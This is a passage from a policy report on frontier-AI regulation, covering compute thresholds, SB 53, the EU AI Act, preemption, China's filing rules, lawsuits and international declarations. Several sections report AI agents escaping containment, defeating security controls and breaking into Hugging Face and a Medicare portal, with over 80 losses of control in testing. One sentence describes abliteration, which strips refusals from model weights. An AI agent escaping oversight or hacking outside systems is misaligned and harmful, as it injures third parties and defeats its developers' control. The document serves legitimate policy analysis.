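All three laws in the table use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on making a model, to decide which models deserve special attention. A common estimate for the first and usually largest stage of training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.

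The first stage of training a model with 400 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 4.8 × 10^25. That is nearly five times the European threshold but less than half the American one. A developer using 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a realistic speed would reach the European threshold in about a month and the American one in more than nine months.

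Developers then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from a score. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, even when the developer started from someone else's model. If the company in the example used another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its total would be 7.8 × 10^25, still below the American threshold.

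Under the preamble to the AI Act, computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the total. If the same company had used 4 × 10^25 operations to make another model write practice problems, its European total would rise to 1.18 × 10^26. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the company could argue that its model was still outside the state's law.

Compute has advantages as a legal threshold. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and can't avoid the threshold by making a model deliberately fail a capability test. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies. But it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the capabilities the laws are meant to address.

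In the EU, crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on the model's abilities, number of users and other evidence. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

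### Anthropic's models and the American threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models had used "considerably less" and relays the company's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. The figures therefore appear to count operations in roughly the same way as California's law.

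SB 53 still covers Anthropic. One model above the threshold is enough for the law to apply to a developer, and "most" allows for several exceptions. Another participant in the discussion thought that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, had probably exceeded the threshold. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it accepts that the law applies.

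The effect on individual models is larger. SB 53's duty to publish a report at release and its definitions of a critical safety incident apply only to frontier models, so most of Anthropic's 2026 releases seem to have fallen outside both. Anthropic publishes long safety documents for its models anyway, but SB 53 would not require a less forthcoming developer to do the same for an equally capable model. New York's threshold would have the same effect.

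The gap will grow if algorithms keep improving. Suppose a certain level of hacking ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods halve the requirement each year. By the year after next, a newcomer could reach that level with 5 × 10^25 operations, without ever becoming a frontier developer. The biggest companies would still have duties, since they will presumably keep training the biggest models, but the law would not cover a growing number of dangerous models made by others.

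Europe's threshold works better because many models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations still exceed 10^25, and the Commission can designate models that fall below that. California could lower its threshold to 10^25 and rely on the revenue test to spare small companies. That would cover more of today's important models, though as algorithms improve, important models would eventually fall below the new threshold too.

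A legal threshold could also be based on measurements of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The data in Kaplan's reply to him show why loss alone would be a poor legal test. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for the differences, and a limit on loss would encourage developers to do more of it.

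Kaplan preferred combining tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI does. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. Such tests measure the danger more directly, but a developer gets most of the results only after it has built the model. A proposed California ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would have a new state commission define a capability threshold and combine it with measures of a company's size. It would make sense to keep compute as an early warning and let a regulator add models based on such tests, which is close to what the AI Act already does.

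### California's plans to go further

California is moving beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on certifying independent organisations that assess AI models and on regulating AI auditors. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed on 18 September and cited AI agents that had defeated security controls and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

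The order led to recommendations in November. Under these, the state would write baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the recommendations as an alternative to Washington's voluntary approach.

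The recommendations would turn SB 53 into a different kind of law. A company now largely decides for itself what counts as safe enough, and California checks whether it has published its decision and kept to it. Under the changes, the state would need staff who can set technical standards and judge, perhaps within hours, whether to shut a model down. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Congress could also block them.

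### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, called for a single national standard, and asked his advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state ones.

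The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June. That case concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers uses such as software that ranks job applicants. A ruling against Colorado would not necessarily affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Without a federal statute, opponents of the frontier laws would have to rely on the Constitution. They could argue that California is regulating business across the whole country, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law barring the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. They could also argue that forced publication violates free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated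 hate speech and other controversial content. A safety framework is more technical than those reports, but it still requires a company to state its opinion on catastrophic risk, so the free speech argument has some chance.

Congress is the larger threat to state AI laws. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that it could conflict with California's plans for testing and controlling AI development. The draft would probably also affect much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the next Congress begins.

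Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for one model. So far this argument is weak against frontier laws, because New York copied much of California's law and the AI Act requires more than either. The argument would be stronger if California gained the power to shut models down. A California order could cut off customers in Texas who had no vote on it, and another state might want the same model kept running.

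The states' best reply is that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the national standard that Trump called for in December 2025 is meant to be "minimally burdensome". A federal law with real testing duties might well justify preempting SB 53, which is weak in several respects. But if state laws were preempted and only a voluntary framework remained, the EU would be the main authority able to fine an American developer for failing to assess its frontier models.

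### Twenty countries and blocs without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models built by companies in the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have large markets or regional influence but no frontier developer. It reviews their laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning dangerous uses, and reporting incidents.

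Sixteen of the 20 had provisions on at least three of the subjects, so governments broadly agree on what to worry about. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Developers there therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to test, how to test and what to do about a bad result, unless another country's law applies. Like UK AISI and CAISI, almost every public body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings.

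Similarly, the bans addressed what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. For example, a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children lets police pursue the user but does not require the developer to remove that ability from the model. Binding duties usually fall on banks, online platforms and other businesses that regulators already supervise.

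These are counts of provisions, so a detailed statute and a sentence in a national strategy may count about the same. The paper is also a working draft. These limitations are unlikely to explain its main finding, because the researchers recorded where they had confirmed that no rule existed, as well as the rules they found, and they would not easily overlook a binding evaluation duty on developers.

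South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but modest. Companies whose systems used at least 10^26 operations in training must identify, assess and reduce risks themselves, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

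Other countries may benefit from the EU's rules without copying them. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on this. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra safety paperwork only for Europe. The other is that the main safety measures change the model itself, and making a different model for each market costs too much. Each view could be right about different duties. A customer in Kenya gains nothing from a risk report that stays with the AI Office, but does benefit if the developer trains the model to refuse help with biological weapons.

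### China's filing system

China, which the survey excludes because it has frontier developers, has gone further in controlling releases. Since August 2023, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies have required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public. Regulators review each filing and test the service, and companies normally wait for this process to finish before a general launch.

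The company first assesses itself. Technical guidance from 2024 told developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to test the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Developers also had to check that the model refused at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and did not refuse too many harmless ones. A national standard with similar requirements replaced the guidance in November 2025. The company sends its results to the local branch of the CAC, which can run its own tests before passing the application to the national office.

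Chinese developers therefore do much of the testing themselves, as American ones do, but in China an official can keep the product off the market. The list of risks also has different priorities, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. These tests would detect criticism of the Communist Party more reliably than the ability to break into a hardened computer network.

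The filing rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If an unreleased agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an outside organisation, China's hacking and cybersecurity laws might apply, but the laboratory would have had no duty to file the model with the CAC.

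## How voluntary promises become legally binding

A company's voluntary promise can become legally binding in several ways. A statute may treat following an industry code as evidence of compliance, or require a company to follow rules it wrote for itself. Regulators can sue over a false promise, courts can use common industry practice to decide what counts as careless, and a government can include a safety test in a purchase contract. These methods matter most in the United States, where Congress has passed no law on frontier models. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI partly over the company's public statements about testing.

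### Signing the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states judged it adequate a few weeks later.

A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to show that it meets the AI Act. For example, the Act requires providers to test models by up-to-date methods but does not specify those methods. If the AI Office asks Google, which has signed, whether it tested a Gemini model this way, Google can show that it took the steps in the Code. A company that had not signed would have to persuade officials that its own methods were good enough. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments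 into account when it sets a fine.

A signatory that skipped a step in the Code would lose its simplest defence, and officials could compare its conduct with its written promise. Any fine would still be for violating the Act, because breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet all its duties under the Act and prove that it does so by "alternative adequate means". Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters. The Commission warned that companies outside the Code might get more requests for information and for access to their models. It also suggested that these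 companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. Officials would therefore probably use the Code to judge Meta's own measures, even though Meta hadn't signed it.

The Code is meant to be used until harmonised standards are ready. The Commission requests these technical standards from European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Once it cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so officials must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. The Code gives weaker protection. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them and companies may choose other ways to comply. The process is slow, and CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems.

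The Commission has not yet fined a developer under these rules, so it is unclear how much signing counts in a developer's favour. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed long before their agents broke into other organisations, and the AI Office still sent them formal requests for information.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company chooses the rules, and the state can then punish it for breaking them, even if nobody is harmed. The law also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. As the California State Assembly noted in its analysis, legislators softened that ban by exempting statements made reasonably and in good faith.

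The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of breaching the duty to comply, saying the company broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give the model a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

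OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the May framework explained how its practices matched particular regulations. It had published assessments of the new models under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "critical" rating for hacking. That may answer the complaint about hacking, but the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of the assessments in its framework when it releases a model. OpenAI therefore seems either to have skipped an assessment of loss of control or to have left out the result, unless it can show that some other part of its testing counts.

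The accusation also shows why a company's lawyers might prefer a vague framework. OpenAI had promised a numbered rating. If it had promised only to "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project would have had little to compare with its conduct. A developer can also put its ambitious commitments and its legally required ones in separate documents. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that both documents count, though no court has decided this.

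SB 53 somewhat limits this temptation. A large developer's framework must address ten subjects. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see if it has weakened its commitments. But a company could still comply by accurately describing a weak practice. Ziosi and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

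Pressure to add detail may instead come from Europe. Signatories to the EU Code agree to assess the same four risks as OpenAI, and also to define measurable tiers. If a developer writes one framework for both Europe and California, its voluntary European commitments may become enforceable in California.

Breaches are also hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers well. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address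 the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Federal standards in place of state reporting

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard instead of California's own rules on reporting incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. Once a developer tells the office that it will follow the designated standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules, but failing to meet it violates California law.

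Guidance is the surprising item on that list, because federal guidance can be non-binding. Suppose CAISI published voluntary advice that developers should report serious incidents to it within ten days. If California designated the advice and Anthropic chose to follow it, a report on day 12 would breach state law, even though the federal government could not punish the delay and California's ordinary rule allows 15 days.

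This arrangement spares developers from reporting the same incident twice, but it could leave California less well informed. The federal standard does not have to require any report to the state, so the state office responsible for responding to incidents might have to get the details from the federal government. Developers would still have to provide the frameworks, release reports and summaries of internal risks that California requires.

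The unpublished federal framework for testing new models would be a poor candidate. It would need reporting rules that match California's, and state officials would struggle to defend a public regulation based on a secret text.

### Lawsuits over false assurances

American law has long punished businesses for deceiving the public, even about promises they had no duty to make. Privacy law grew partly this way. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission began suing companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no general federal law required companies to have them. Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Companies also learned to write policies that promised very little, and AI developers may do the same with their safety frameworks.

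California is now trying this approach against a frontier developer. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

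The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those episodes may have been trivial. The number is more damaging if OpenAI had described its containment as reliable than if it had said openly that containment sometimes fails.

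*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces. If other labs do face the same problem, that may be a good reason to sue them too, but it would not refute the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

The state has to show only that those statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on them. California's Supreme Court set a useful precedent in 2002, when it allowed a suit against Nike over press releases and letters that defended conditions in its overseas factories. The court treated them as commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than political debate. OpenAI's blog posts about safety could fall into the same category. OpenAI's best defence may be that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too general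 to be true or false.

The older law may also cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would. The state wants $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and California courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

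An injunction might matter more than the money. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to use the safeguards it had claimed to use, and OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt if it did not. The nuisance claim could lead to a similar order even if every public statement was true, because that claim concerns the danger rather than what OpenAI promised.

The suit also gives the state a way to demand evidence, something SB 53 mostly lacks. Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI, but the state says it received only "a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath.

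Pledges can create the same kind of exposure, but only if they are specific. The Joint Commitment lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, which Wheeler (2026) objects to in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise, but could much more easily prove that a signatory had announced the hiring of an auditor without hiring one.

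Investors have similar protection. Securities law forbids false statements that would matter to a reasonable buyer of a company's shares, whether the sale is public or private. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. A developer that told investors it had contained a dangerous model, while its engineers were reporting escapes, could face a similar case. Courts are less likely to accept complaints about general assurances. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the insurer Cigna because its statements about legal compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. No securities case over a frontier developer's safety promises appears to have reached judgment.

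### Industry practice as the standard of care

Under the law of negligence, a person or company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that results. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable partly by looking at what others in the same business do. A voluntary practice can therefore gain legal weight without new legislation. If most frontier developers cut their test environments off from the internet and watched their agents continuously, a developer that did neither would look careless.

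Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The ruling weakens OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the same problem, because a court could conclude that all of them had been careless.

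The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may test these ideas. The evidence that the attack was foreseeable is fairly strong if the state is right about the earlier warning signs. Hugging Face also has good records of what the agents did. It reconstructed more than 17,000 of their recorded actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

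Proving loss may be harder, because California courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses for negligence. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face's customers might face the same objection if they lost time and money because of the attack but it damaged nothing they owned.

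Another suit does not raise the question of reasonable care. In September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). LASST relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

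That law removes an excuse, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case. The computer crime law punishes those who act "knowingly", and OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. LASST may also have to show that it was a victim, since the computers belonged to Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Instead of suing, the most obvious plaintiff, Hugging Face, made two requests of OpenAI. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records for researchers to study and to commit $100 million in computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A company that does business with frontier developers has reasons to prefer a settlement, but courts can develop a negligence rule only by deciding cases that somebody brings.

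SB 53 could strengthen negligence claims against developers that ignore their own frameworks. California courts may presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A victim could argue that such a developer broke SB 53 and was therefore negligent. Nobody has tested this argument, and a court might reject it because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Obeying SB 53 does not protect a developer from other claims, because the law leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

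Negligence law also raises the vagueness problem. California courts have admitted companies' internal safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a developer with strict rules gives plaintiffs stronger evidence against it than a developer with none. The best solution is to judge careless companies by their competitors' stricter practices, so that they gain no advantage from having no rules.

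### Conditions of government purchase

A government can also make a voluntary standard binding by refusing to buy from companies that don't meet it. A company that wants the sale agrees to the standard in its contract, so violating the standard becomes a breach.

In cybersecurity, a standard that began as advice became a condition of selling to the US Defense Department, the world's largest military buyer. NIST published a set of security controls for sensitive government information held by outside organisations. The Defense Department then wrote the controls into its contracts and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply, but mostly let them assess themselves. In November 2025 it began phasing in a certification scheme that requires outside assessors for some contracts.

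Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid. The Act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal cybersecurity rules. If a contract required a developer to test its models for dangerous hacking ability, an engineer who knew the company had faked the results would have a financial reason to report it.

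The US government has already used its purchasing power to influence frontier developers, though not to require tests for catastrophic risk. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A buyer can also press a developer to loosen its own restrictions. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

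Purchasing rules are quick to write because they need no new statute, but a later administration can drop them just as quickly. They also cover only what the government buys, so a developer could sell federal agencies a carefully tested version of a model and sell everyone else a less tested one. A condition about the company's whole development process, such as secure storage of all its model weights, would be harder to confine to one customer.

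### Licensed verifiers and a safe harbour

A more ambitious proposal would have governments license private organisations to check AI developers. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version called "regulatory markets" in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Licensed private regulators would write detailed rules to achieve them, and developers would have to hire one of these regulators.

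Later versions make the scheme voluntary and offer legal protection as an incentive to join. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. It did not pass that year. Dean Ball has proposed a similar bargain for frontier developers. Under such a scheme, OpenAI might choose a verifier, give it access to test results and monitoring systems, and fix the faults the verifier found. If a certified model later caused harm, OpenAI could use the certificate to defeat a negligence claim.

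Supporters have a reasonable case. Private verifiers could offer the speed and competition that Mueller and Yoo value in private standards, and pay higher salaries than a government office. The state would only need to judge whether each verifier's method worked. Developers would know in advance what care the law expected, instead of waiting for a jury to decide after a disaster. A valuable safe harbour would also give them a reason to accept inspections they might otherwise refuse.

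Verifiers might compete by being lenient, since a developer that dislikes a strict verifier can hire an easier one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of their own mortgage securities and could shop around. The pressure might be worse in frontier AI because there are so few customers. A verifier with four clients would lose perhaps a quarter of its income by failing one of them.

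An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can reduce the problem. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group from a sample of 473 factories. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the group, paid the auditors from a central fund, and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

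A licensing law for AI verifiers could copy all of these rules. Repeating the verifiers' checks would be the hardest part. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney in an afternoon, but repeating a test of a frontier model takes scarce experts, secure access and a lot of computing. The state would therefore need some of the expertise it had hoped to get from private verifiers. UK AISI and CAISI already have some of it, so a government testing body might be best placed to repeat the checks.

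The scope of the safe harbour matters as much as the choice of verifier. A certificate that gave complete immunity would leave victims uncompensated when the verifier made a mistake. A weaker version would only create a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. If certified agents broke into a company's servers, the company could still win damages by showing that the developer had hidden evidence from the verifier or changed its safeguards after the inspection.

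## International agreements and evaluation networks

California can sue OpenAI over a misleading promise, and the European Commission can fine it for breaking the AI Act, but no international body can do either. Governments use international agreements on frontier models to set common test methods, publish findings that others can compare, and try to warn one another about incidents. In principle they could also accept mutual limits, such as a level of hacking ability at which every country would stop a release, but none of the arrangements in the table sets one.

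| Arrangement | What it adds | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | Common methods and joint tests | Member | Not a member | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Company reports in a common format | Supported it as a G7 member | Not involved | None |
| September 2026 call | A request for shared standards and perhaps a new institution | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
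| Paris Declaration | Promises on evaluation, accountability and alerts | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed in 2024 | Did not sign | Binds states that ratify it, once it is in force |

### The September call

The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 signatory countries the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September.

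The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for giving independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring states together when a model passes an agreed level of capability.

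The first request has an odd addressee, because the signatories were mostly heads of government, and only a government can make testing mandatory, while a company can just promise to test its models. The signatories were also cautious about the new institution, proposing only to "explore" it.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

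### The Paris Declaration

President Macron of France hosted the talks that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November. About 50 people took part, according to Stanciuc, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although the United States did not sign.

The nine governments on Government.nl's list are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has only six governments but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. In the French presidency's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results on "verification", transparency, incident reporting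 and risk management. The Canadian version omits "verification".

The first of the three commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and models that escape human control. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming methods and test results. This would be useful because two institutes can now test the same model with different tools and get results that can't be compared. But the signatories did not set a date or say who would run the repository.

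The second commitment, on responsibility, is that companies will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The requirements vary by country, since many governments have set no binding standards for frontier models. Governments only recognised the need for laws on who pays when an AI system causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

Developers made more specific promises. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Those qualifications may let them change little. Their strongest promise is to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. OpenAI's agent was in internal use when it broke into the Medicare portal, so this promise covers a real danger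 that much legislation misses.

However, it covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes downloaded copies of open models. Users can also remove these models' safeguards. One method, "abliteration", edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it, but did not promise any particular remedy.

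The third commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. The signatories want companies and governments to classify incidents the same way and promptly share news of serious ones. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and they set no deadline and named no office to receive alerts. The one firm promise under this commitment is that governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

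Governments have agreed on a firmer alert system before. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a treaty that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect reactors, which probably made it easier to accept. An AI version could require governments to pass on reports from their developers when a model has broken into a computer system abroad. Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI's email about Medicare, and even a slow official channel might have alerted it sooner.

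CeSIA criticises the Paris text mainly over enforcement, but the group also wants limits on AI. It helped organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures supported in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. With a few weeks left, neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration contains such a prohibition.

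The missing signatures weaken the declaration as much as the missing penalties do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the US government, which has the most direct power over them, did not. Neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. France, Finland and the Netherlands can act through the EU's AI Act, while the other six governments that signed have less legal power to act. Still, the declaration lets outsiders hold the companies to public commitments. If OpenAI turned out to have no means of stopping a model during training, a regulator could compare this with the company's public promise.

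### The evaluation network

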